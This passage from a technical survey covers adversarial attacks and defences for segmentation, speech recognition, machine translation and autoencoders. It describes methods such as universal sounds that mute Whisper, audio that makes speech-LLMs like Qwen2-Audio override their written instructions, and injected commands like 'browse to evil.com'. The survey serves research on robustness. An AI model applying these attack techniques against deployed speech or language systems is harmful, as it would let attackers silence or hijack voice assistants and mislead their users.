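A segmentation network usually has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into a map. Developers normally start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues started with one that they had adversarially trained on ImageNet in earlier work, then trained the whole network adversarially at 4/255. Their results on PASCAL-VOC show the effect of starting with this backbone.

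| Starting backbone | Attack steps per example | Epochs | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 88.6% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 88.6% | 71.5% |

Two attack steps and 50 epochs (passes through the training data) are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but in segmentation they produced almost no robustness with an ordinary backbone. The same training worked with a robust backbone. With five attack steps and six times as many epochs, the ordinary backbone did about as well as the robust one, as the last two rows show. Starting from a robust backbone therefore mostly saves training time, and it probably doesn't give the finished model a kind of robustness that segmentation training can't.

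Robustness learned in classification transfers only partly to segmentation. Every model in the table also had adversarial training on segmentation, so the comparison can't show how much a robust backbone would contribute alone. Croce and colleagues also tried the new losses in training and, as they had expected, found no improvement over cross-entropy. A loss that ignores badly misclassified pixels is useful for an attack, but a model in training needs to learn from those pixels.

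PASCAL-VOC is also a fairly easy dataset. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes plus background, the same design scored 70.5% on unaltered images, 55.5% at 4/255 and 26.4% at 8/255. Its backbone, used as an ImageNet classifier, scored 72.7% on unaltered images and 49.5% at 4/255. The segmentation model kept more of its accuracy, but this doesn't show that segmentation is the more robust task, because a segmentation map gets partial credit for the pixels it labels correctly, while a classifier's single label is either right or wrong.

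### Background pixels and small objects

Pixel accuracy on PASCAL-VOC has a more basic problem, which the figures in Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, make plain. Background accounts for 74% of the pixels in the validation set. A program that ignored the image and labelled everything "background" would therefore score about 74% under any attack, slightly more than the 71.7% of the best models above. (Its mIoU would be only about 3.5%, far below theirs, so the trained models are doing something useful.)

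Halmosi and colleagues suspected that published defended segmentation models were less robust than reported, because they were almost as accurate on unaltered images as undefended models. In image classification, making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on such images. They attacked 22 defended models at 8/255 with ten attacks, including an earlier, four-loss version of SEA and two of their own, and kept the worst result for each image.

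Every model trained on batches of half adversarial and half ordinary images fell to nearly zero on every measure. These included the DDC-AT models and the researchers' own reproductions of a defence based on SegPGD. Training on adversarial images alone preserved some accuracy under attack but greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. One such model scored 79% on unaltered PASCAL-VOC images, not far above the all-background program, and 39% under attack. On object pixels alone, its accuracy fell from 41% to 8%.

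The models from Croce and colleagues did best. Here are the results for the smaller of the two that Halmosi and colleagues tested:

| Measure | Unaltered | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75% | 71.84% |
| Pixel accuracy, object pixels only | 86.39% | 52.99% |
| mIoU, pooled over all images | 72.09% | 32.79% |
| mIoU, calculated per image and then averaged | 74.07% | 13.20% |

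The first row supports SEA, since ten attacks left the model at almost the same accuracy as the original three, though the two groups prepared the images slightly differently. The last row is much worse for the model. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias, with the model more robust on large objects than on small ones.

Pooling pixels across images can hide the loss of a small object. In a hypothetical pair of 250,000-pixel photographs, a bird covers 90,000 pixels in one and 1,000 in the other. If an attack deletes only the small bird, pixel accuracy is still 99.8%, and the pooled IoU for "bird" is 90,000/91,000, or 98.9%. Calculated per image, the IoU is 100% for the first and 0% for the second, an average of 50%. If the small object were a distant pedestrian instead of a bird, the per-image average would clearly be the figure to use.

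However, lost objects may not be the whole explanation. In the group's detailed results, one of the ten attacks, PDPGD, lowered this model's pixel accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37% and its pooled mIoU from 72% to 69%, yet its per-image mIoU fell from 74% to 20%. It's hard to see how so few changed pixels could delete the small objects in most photographs. Stray pixels could be part of the cause. If a photograph contains no sheep and the model labels ten pixels "sheep", the IoU for sheep in that image is zero, and the image's average drops sharply even though the map looks almost unchanged. Halmosi and colleagues support their explanation with the distribution of scores and with example maps in which small birds vanish. A breakdown of accuracy by object size would test it more directly.

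No single attack was best against all the models. One of the group's own attacks tended to work best on undefended models, while the SEA attacks were more useful against the most robust ones. A segmentation benchmark that uses only one attack is therefore likely to rank some models too high.

### A survey of 76 segmentation models

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers far more models with weaker attacks. It runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each and takes the lowest mIoU. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, almost all of the 76 segmentation models failed completely, so the results don't show which designs were better. Accuracy on ordinary images has risen steadily, but robustness has not kept up.

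Weak attacks are enough to support that conclusion, since a stronger attack could only lower the scores further. The benchmark also found that models kept somewhat more of their mIoU under L2 attacks, and that the models with the best ordinary mIoU also tended to do best under those attacks. The evidence for this more hopeful finding is weaker, because twenty steps may not have found the worst perturbations. The two norms also allow different amounts of change, so a higher score under L2 may only mean that the L2 budget was easier.

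Larger models were not reliably more robust. Mask2Former resisted both kinds of attack better than InternImage, which has many more parameters. Models with transformer backbones handled fog, blur and other natural corruptions better than those with convolutional backbones, but robustness to these corruptions was only loosely related to robustness under L2 attacks.

### A certificate for every pixel

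All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds, because a new attack could lower any of them. Randomized smoothing, which supplied the certificates for diffusion classifiers, can also certify a segmentation map. It segments many noisy copies of the image and assigns each pixel its most common label.

The vote is stable because an attacker's change shifts each noisy copy by only the length of that change. If the change is short compared with the standard deviation σ of the noise, the noisy copies of the original and altered images come from largely overlapping distributions. By the formula given for diffusion classifiers, a label that wins 93.3% of the votes at σ = 0.25 keeps its majority under any change shorter than 0.375.

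The true share is unknown because the program can only draw a sample of noisy copies. Suppose all 100 copies in a sample agree on a pixel. If the true share were below 93.3%, this would happen less than once in 1,000 times, so the program can certify the pixel out to 0.375 with a 0.1% risk of error.

That risk is small for a classifier, which outputs one label. A segmentation map has perhaps 100,000 labels, and a 0.1% risk on each one could mean about 100 false certificates in a single image. This is a multiple-testing problem, since some tests will succeed by chance if enough are run. All the pixels also share the same noisy copies of the image, so an unlucky sample could affect a whole region.

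The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of any false certificate in the map at 0.1% means allowing each pixel a risk of one in 100 million. A unanimous vote of 100 copies then guarantees a share of only 83.2%, and the certified length shrinks from 0.375 to 0.24. The number of copies needed to offset this grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels, and 267 unanimous copies restore the length to 0.375.

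More copies won't help where the votes are divided, as they often are along the edges of objects. If the program had to certify every pixel or none, a few such pixels would leave the whole image uncertified. It makes more sense to leave only those pixels uncertified and report the share of pixels that are both certified and correct. This share may understate accuracy under attack, since a single perturbation may not be able to flip all the uncertified pixels at once.

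The larger problem is that these guarantees cover much smaller changes than the attacks above allow. A PASCAL-VOC image cropped to 473 by 473 pixels has 671,187 colour values, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 25.7 in Euclidean length. A certificate for 0.375 covers about 1.5% of that length, or roughly a tenth of a brightness level per value if the change is spread evenly.

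Kumar and Goldstein's certificate, described at the start, treats the whole segmentation map as one output and bounds how much it can change, so it needs no multiple-testing correction for the number of pixels. But it doesn't identify which pixels are safe. A 5% bound on the change in a street scene's map would still hold if an attacker erased a pedestrian who covers 1% of it.

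## Speech recognition and machine translation

Many speech recognisers and translation systems generate their output one piece at a time, so an early mistake can affect everything after it, whereas a segmentation model labels all its pixels at once. An attacker can make almost inaudible changes to a speech recogniser's input, but must change at least one whole character to alter a sentence given to a translation system.

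### A targeted attack on DeepSpeech

The Houdini attack could make a speech recogniser output a chosen phrase only if that phrase sounded similar to the one actually spoken. Soon afterwards, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made the recogniser DeepSpeech output any phrase they wanted.

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To get a transcript, it merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks, so the frames "c, c, blank, a, t, t" become "cat". Many frame sequences produce the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of those sequences' probabilities. The training loss, called CTC loss, is the negative logarithm of that sum.

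The attacker knows the model's weights and uses gradient descent to find a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × CTC loss of the target phrase

where c sets how much the target phrase matters compared with the size of the change. A loudness limit also applies. Each time the recogniser outputs the target phrase, the attacker lowers the limit and continues, until the search finds no further solution.

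Carlini and Wagner measured the loudness of the change δ relative to the recording in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀ of the largest value in δ divided by the largest value in the recording. At −20 dB, the change's peak is a tenth as high as the recording's. A limit in decibels is therefore an L-infinity budget that scales with the volume of the speech.

They took 100 recordings and chose ten random wrong phrases for each. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs, and they counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. They also tried other starting points and targets:

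| Attack | Loudness of the change | Its peak, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a random phrase | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| Classical music to a phrase | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| Speech to 50 characters per second | −18 dB on average | 13% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

They compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But the changes ranged from about −45 to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the change's peak is 18% of the recording's, so some were probably easy to hear.

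With CTC loss, as with cross-entropy in segmentation, an attack keeps working on parts of the output where it has already succeeded. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the attack keeps strengthening the "A" although only the "X" needs to change. Carlini and Wagner wrote a second loss that ignores frames where the target character already has the highest probability. It reduced the average loudness of the perturbation to −38 dB, but the results were reliable only against greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame. Against beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts, the output often resembled the target without matching it.

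A single large gradient step, like the one that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, could make the speech recogniser produce a wrong transcript, but not one the attacker had chosen. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. The linear explanation of adversarial examples therefore seems to fit this recogniser less well than it fits image classifiers.

### Playing the sound through air

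The attack works on the digital file, but when Carlini and Wagner played their examples through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone, the recogniser no longer output the target phrase. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech also undid the attack. They could make the examples survive such noise by making the adversarial change about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression took an increase of about 15 dB.

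Later attacks worked when played over the air. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) credits Qin and colleagues with a 2019 version that used psychoacoustic masking, which hides the change under louder sounds in the recording. But Protopopov (2026) reports in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can usually hear over-the-air attacks.

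An attacker can also regenerate the speech so that it keeps its words but sounds different. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes such an attack, which searches among voice-converted versions of the speech instead of adding noise to the recording. The threat model is different because the result has to sound like natural speech but doesn't have to sound like the original recording.

### Random and adversarial noise in Whisper

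OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed audio, handles background noise unusually well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also resists adversarial noise. They used PGD with an L2 budget and compared Whisper with a recogniser built with the SpeechBrain toolkit and trained on a much smaller dataset of audiobooks.

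The table gives word error rates on audiobook recordings. The random noise has the same Euclidean length as the speech, while the adversarial noise has 1% of that length (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB).

| Model | Parameters | No noise | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
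| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Under random noise, Whisper small made far fewer errors than the SpeechBrain model, but under adversarial noise the two made almost the same number. For every Whisper model in the table, adversarial noise did slightly more damage than random noise 100 times its size.

Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's training did not make it more resistant to untargeted attacks. Comparing models of similar size supports this, although the English-only version of Whisper small did somewhat better, at 53.9%. Larger models were clearly more robust to both kinds of noise. With only one non-Whisper model for comparison, we can't tell how much of that improvement would also appear in a large model trained on less data.

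They also tried to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They tested only 17 recordings, and the attack worked on 9 to 17 of them (53% to 100%), depending on the model. They state that a success required a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the average ratios they report for the medium and large models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so they can't have applied that rule consistently.

The standard attack worked poorly on Whisper. Olivier and Raj noticed that the first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss, which helped the attack succeed.

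Adding random noise to the input before transcription gave partial protection. For Whisper base, a smaller model, the noise cut the word error rate under the 40 dB attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%.

### Stopping the decoder at its first step

Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and an autoregressive decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder receives the processed sound and all the tokens it has already written. The probability of a transcript is therefore a product:

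P(transcript | recording) = P(token 1 | recording) × P(token 2 | recording, token 1) × …

The decoder stops transcribing when it produces a special end token. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty, whatever the recording contains.

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a universal attack, which works on recordings the attacker has never heard. They added a short sound to the start of many training recordings and used gradient descent to adjust it until the end token became the most probable first token. The sound, which probably resembles static, lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 audio samples), and an amplitude limit of 0.02 keeps it quieter than typical speech.

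For each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest size to medium, a sound learned for that model made it return an empty transcript for more than 97% of new audiobook recordings. A random sound of the same length had no such effect. The few recordings on which the attack failed were mostly long, and on those it still shortened the medium model's transcripts from an average of 43 words to 25.

DeepSpeech outputs an empty transcript only if a blank or a space scores highest in every frame, and a ten-second recording has 500 frames. With Whisper, the attacker has to change only one decision. This attack also leaves the speech unaltered, so the attacker doesn't need access to the recording, only the chance to play something before it.

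The sounds transferred well to other kinds of English speech, where more than 90% of transcripts were still empty, but less well to other tasks. When Whisper medium translated French speech into English, the sound learned for transcription produced empty output on only 10.5% of recordings. Each sound is also specific to the model it was trained against, although Raina and colleagues could train one sound against several models together.

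Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that a quieter sound could silence Whisper. A sound learned on the small English model, at a quarter of the original attack's amplitude, silenced that model on 94.8% of recordings but never silenced the tiny model. They also report that a sound of about 0.4 seconds can still be effective.

As a defence, they removed high frequencies from the input, which weakened the attack most when the cut-off was between 6.5 and 7 kHz. But they had learned the sound without the filter, and an adaptive attacker could include the filter during learning, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. The Whisper experiments also covered only the two smaller English models, mostly with a single run per setting.

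### Newer speech models

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, tried the same approach on two models that connect a speech encoder to a large language model and accept written instructions, such as "transcribe the speech". The table shows the share of recordings on which the added sound led to an empty output.

| Length of the sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
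|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

The short sound that muted Whisper failed on both models, but a longer one worked. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' size, since they have about nine times as many parameters as Whisper medium. The models also differ from Whisper in design and training, so size may not be the only reason.

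Beam search helped Granite-Speech because an empty output has to score higher than several longer candidates, and the model's default scoring favours longer outputs. It is only a partial defence, since at 3.2 seconds the word error rate was still 58.4% and the non-empty outputs sometimes repeated the same phrase.

An attacker can target speech by gender or language. One adversarial sound emptied 92.2% of the transcripts of women's speech and 14.7% of those of men's speech. Another emptied the transcripts of 92.6% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, although the error rate for English rose from 5.6% to 14.9%.

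An adversarial sound can also override the written instruction. With such a sound, Qwen2-Audio transcribed English speech when asked to translate it into French. Its word error rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when it was asked directly for a transcript. In all these attacks, the attacker uses the model's weights to learn the sound, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether the attacks work without access to the weights.

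### How one wrong token affects the rest

A classifier outputs one label, so an error can't affect other outputs. In segmentation, the attacker has to change each pixel's label, though one perturbation acts on all of them. DeepSpeech is similar, because its network doesn't take the letters it has already output as input. An autoregressive decoder chooses each token based on the previous ones, so a wrong token influences every later choice.

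Suppose a decoder gets 98% of words right when the earlier words are correct, but only 70% once it has made an error. If an attacker forces an error in the first of 20 words, the transcript will have about 1 + 19 × 0.30 = 6.7 wrong words on average. If the error didn't affect later words, it would have about 1.4.

The most damaging errors are in tokens that control the output. Before the multilingual versions of Whisper transcribe a recording, they choose a token for its language. Olivier and Raj attacked only that choice, with noise at 45 dB. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the transcripts were mostly a meaningless mixture of two languages. (A rate above 100% is possible because added words count as errors.)

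Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, found a similar all-or-nothing effect when they added a sound to French speech to make Whisper translate it instead of transcribing it. Stronger sounds worked on more recordings, but each output was either almost entirely in English or almost entirely in French. One plausible reason is that once the decoder has written a few English words, more English becomes the most likely continuation. The strongest sound caused Whisper to translate about 98% of recordings. It lasted 5.12 seconds and had 100 times the amplitude limit of the muting attack, so a listener would almost certainly hear it.

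An error in an ordinary word may do much less harm. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) shows several Whisper Large transcripts of a ten-word sentence that begins "roaming endlessly around the park". With random noise, Whisper got only the first word wrong, transcribing it as "blooming". Under the strongest attack shown, almost none of the sentence remained, and the transcript ended with "have fun watching people?" three times.

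These examples suggest that attacks do more damage when errors spread, but they don't show how much more. The perturbation in the last example covers the whole recording, so it may have caused many of the errors directly. A cleaner test would leave the recording unaltered, force one wrong word into the transcript, and count the errors that follow.

### When a changed translation is an error

A translation that changes after an edit to the source sentence may still be correct. The edit may have altered the sentence's meaning, as in the earlier example of the patient in pain, or the new output may be another correct translation of the same meaning.

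Early work mostly looked at the damage to the output. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) showed that a few spelling errors greatly reduced translation quality. Cheng and colleagues then introduced *Seq2Sick* (2018), a targeted attack that changes the source sentence so that a chosen keyword appears in the translation. Adding the keyword to the source would achieve this trivially, so a fair test also has to check that the source doesn't contain it.

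Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a criterion that covers both sides. An attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let t be the similarity between the model's original translation and a human reference translation, and let t′ be the same similarity after the attack. The relative loss of meaning in the translation is

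d = (t − t′) / t

or zero if t′ is at least as high as t. The attack succeeds if s + d is greater than 1. This is the same as saying that d is greater than 1 − s, so that the translation has lost more meaning than the source.

Human judges or an automatic score can measure the similarity. Michel and colleagues compared three automatic scores with human ratings and chose chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. It correlated best with the ratings, but only at about 0.5 for English and 0.6 for French.

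In one of their examples, the French sentence is "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", and the human translation is "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits." The attack misspells three words, as "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". The model's translation changes from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus." The source similarity is 0.8089 and the relative loss in the translation is 0.8406, so

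s + d = 0.8089 + 0.8406 ≈ 1.65

The source lost about 0.19 of its meaning by this measure and the translation lost 0.84, so the attack clearly succeeded.

A second example shows a weakness of the automatic score. The attack changes "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changes from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The altered source scores only 0.5446 because two misspellings affect much of a short sentence, although a French reader would still understand it. The measured loss in the translation is zero, apparently because the new output matches the reference, "This is from July, 1969", no worse than the old one did, even though the month is missing. The sum is 0.54, so the attack counts as a failure under the criterion, though a human judge might well disagree.

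### Attacks that keep the meaning

PGD can't move a word by a small amount, so Michel and colleagues used the gradient to estimate how much each possible word replacement would raise the loss. They replaced three words per sentence under different restrictions. These are the average results for French to English on a transformer, the network design behind most current language models:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity (s) | Loss in translation (d) | s + d |
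|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Ten most similar words | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Misspellings, mostly swapped letters | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the translation but failed the criterion on average, because it damaged the source even more. Only misspellings passed consistently across models and languages. Part of their advantage may come from the use of chrF, since swapping two letters leaves most of a word's characters in place. With a different score, replacing words with similar ones preserved the source better than misspelling them for Czech and German.

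The criterion also matters for defence. When a French-to-English model was trained only on misspelled sentences, its loss under the misspelling attack fell from 23.6% to 15.7%, and it translated unaltered sentences about as well as before. Training only on unrestricted replacements made translations of unaltered sentences worse and did not reduce the loss from misspellings. Many of the sentences with unrestricted replacements were paired with translations that were no longer correct.

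### Spelling errors and language models that translate

Training with artificial spelling errors became a common remedy. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that it also helped with real misspellings, though other studies found otherwise.

The problem has since become smaller without such training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added random typing errors to the same texts for older and newer systems. They scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word had an error. For English to French with swapped letters:

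| System | Parameters | Score without errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, one language pair | 233 million | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB, 202 languages | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| TowerInstruct, a language model | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5, a language model | unknown | 88.8 | 4.5 |

The systems performed almost equally well on clean text but very differently on misspelled text. GPT-3.5 did worse on Korean to English, losing 20.9 points. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the results. M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the larger one.

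Peters and Martins found a similar improvement on social media posts, which contain real errors, but nobody chose those errors to cause bad translations. Whisper's much greater resistance to random noise gave it little advantage against adversarial noise, and the same could be true of these translators. Some translation errors may also be harder to notice than before, since NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English as the French source became noisier and their translations got worse.

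### The wrong outputs an attacker can reach

An attacker can choose from far more errors in speech recognition than in object recognition. An ImageNet classifier can assign any of 999 wrong labels to a photograph. DeepSpeech can output 20 characters from one second of sound, and with 26 letters and a space there are 27²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, strings of that length. Most are gibberish, but they include commands such as "open the front door".

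A speech recogniser's larger range of possible outputs doesn't by itself make it easier to fool. A targeted attack has to get every character right, and Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target required the perturbation to be about 0.1 dB louder. The larger range does make a successful attack more useful to the attacker. They point out that an attacker gains little from an arbitrary error such as "sentense" for "sentence", but a chosen command could make a voice assistant act.

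Translation has just as many possible outputs, but an attacker can reach few of them by small edits. For example, suppose the attacker can swap two neighbouring letters in each of three words in a sentence of ten six-letter words, leaving the first and last letters of each word in place. There are 120 ways to choose the words and three possible swaps in each, which gives 120 × 3³ = 3,240 altered sentences. If the translator always gives the same output for the same input, the attacker can choose among at most 3,240 translations.

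A tester can run the translator on all 3,240 sentences and find the worst one, so the measured robustness within this budget is exact and not just an upper bound. If the attacker may replace the three words with any others from a vocabulary of 40,000, there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ altered sentences, which is far too many to check. Most would no longer mean the same as the original.

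## Autoencoders and image reconstruction

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Its only ideal output is its own input, whereas a sentence can have many correct translations. Researchers can therefore measure the damage from an attack by comparing two images, although they still have to decide how different the images must be for the attack to count as successful. Medical image reconstruction also has a correct output, but the scanner records only part of the information needed to produce it.

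### Replacing an image's code

The ABS classifier used variational autoencoders (VAEs) to find which digit's decoder could best reproduce an image. In ordinary use, a VAE's encoder first gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. The VAE draws a random code from these normal distributions, and the decoder turns it into an image. Training maximises

average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

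where x is the image, z is the code, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that stray far from the standard normal distribution.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, describe why someone might attack such a model. Two people share a VAE and send each other codes instead of full images to save bandwidth. An attacker posts a picture of a kitten that contains a small perturbation. The sender compresses it and sends the code, and the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, perhaps a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The attacker never touches the transmitted data. (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* studies a stronger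 attacker, who can change the code itself.)

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried to push the output directly towards a target image, but this only blurred it. They then attacked the code. With the model's weights fixed, they searched for a change d to the original image x that minimised

KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|target)) + C × ‖d‖

while keeping every pixel within the valid range. The decoder doesn't appear in this formula. Once the altered image has the same code as the target, the decoder will draw the target, whatever the input looks like to a person. The constant C sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change small.

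### Comparing autoencoders with classifiers

Tabacof and colleagues ran this attack on 25 pairs of images, with 100 values of C for each pair. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Changes about as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. The attacker had to distort the input heavily to bring the reconstruction close to the target, though tuning C by hand sometimes gave a tolerable compromise.

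The output moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the distortion until the code matched the target's, after which the attack made no further progress. Ordinary autoencoders, whose codes are not random, behaved similarly and were only slightly easier to attack. MNIST models were much harder to attack than SVHN models.

Classifiers seemed to behave differently, because the probability of the wrong class stayed low and then suddenly jumped. But when Tabacof and colleagues converted the probabilities to log-odds, the response was again close to a straight line. They concluded that the classifier's last step, which turns scores into probabilities, hides a gradual change. Here is a hypothetical two-class example in which the correct class's lead falls steadily from 5 to −5:

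| Share of the distortion applied | Lead of the correct class | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20% | 3 | 95.3% |
| 40% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 60% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 80% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 100% | −5 | 0.7% |

The first fifth of the distortion lowers the probability by 4 points, and the same amount in the middle lowers it by 46.

This explains the shape of the curve, but I think it explains less about why classifiers are easier to fool.

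A classifier fails suddenly because its label depends only on which class has the highest score. Converting scores into probabilities doesn't change which class that is, so the label would flip at the same point without the conversion. Changing the label only requires another class to score highest, whereas making an autoencoder produce a particular picture requires getting the whole picture right. Tabacof and colleagues therefore showed that replacing an autoencoder's output is harder than changing a label, which is a weaker claim than that the autoencoder's network is more stable.

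### Three attacks on the same encoder

Kos and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they attacked a classifier and a decoder that read the same code. Their main model was a VAE-GAN, a VAE that learns to draw sharper images by also trying to fool a second network. They tried three attacks:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the codes and changes the image until that classifier gives the wrong label.
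- The output attack changes the image until its reconstruction matches the target's.
- The latent attack changes the image until its code matches the target's.

Each attack was scored by feeding the reconstruction back into the encoder and classifying the result. On MNIST, the classifier attack aimed at "4" made the classifier label every input a 4, but none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. When the latent attack aimed at the average code of all the 4s, between 54% and 100% of the reconstructions counted as a 4, depending on the original digit. It also needed smaller changes on average, with a Euclidean length of 2.96 compared with 3.36 for the classifier attack. Much of the decoder's apparent robustness to the classifier attack therefore came from that attack's choice of loss.

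The attack's success also depended on the choice of target. With one random image per digit as the target, the latent attack turned all the other digits into a "0" but never produced an "8". Targeting the average latent code for "8" raised the success rate to between 12% and 100%.

Kos and colleagues disagree with Tabacof and colleagues about the output attack. In Kos and colleagues' experiments, it worked about as well as the latent attack on MNIST and slightly better on photographs of faces. On SVHN it did much worse, producing about 5 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. It was also the slowest attack, because every step requires a full reconstruction.

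The two groups' overall conclusions are easier to reconcile. Kos and colleagues showed that an attacker can control the output, and Tabacof and colleagues showed that doing so takes a large change. A change of length 2.96 to an MNIST digit is almost twice the budget of 1.5 used in the tests of ABS, and averages about 27 brightness levels per pixel.

Kos and colleagues found an untargeted version of the latent attack less effective, because the distance between latent codes can grow without limit and the search usually ended with an unreasonable image. A fixed perturbation budget avoids this problem. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows that small changes to an image can move its code to very different parts of the latent space.

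### When a high score means a weak attack

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, scored resistance to attack instead of classifying each attack as a success or failure. They plotted the output's remaining distance from the target against the distortion of the input, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is enough to replace the original input with the target. The score is the area under the curve multiplied by 100.

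They tested two simple VAEs and DRAW, which paints an image in several steps and can use an attention mechanism to focus on one part at a time. The averages over three datasets were:

| Autoencoder | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, without attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

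The score of 95 suggests that the attack failed to find good perturbations, because blending the original with the target would do far better against an autoencoder that copies every input perfectly. With such an autoencoder, a 30% blend leaves the output at 70% of its original distance from the target. The distance falls in a straight line as the blend increases, which gives a score of 50. The output attack then cut DRAW's score to 47.

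Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also report the average score across both attacks, which is 71 for DRAW with attention. The lower of the two scores is a better guide, because an attacker can choose the more effective attack. DRAW with attention is still the most resistant of the four models by that measure, but DRAW without attention is no better than a simple VAE. No attack on any model reproduced the target convincingly without visibly distorting the input.

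### Smoother codes and cleaned codes

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness to codes that work like a lookup table. If the encoder adds almost no noise, training doesn't require neighbouring codes to represent similar images, so a small change in the code can produce a completely different image. More noise forces the decoder to produce similar images for neighbouring codes.

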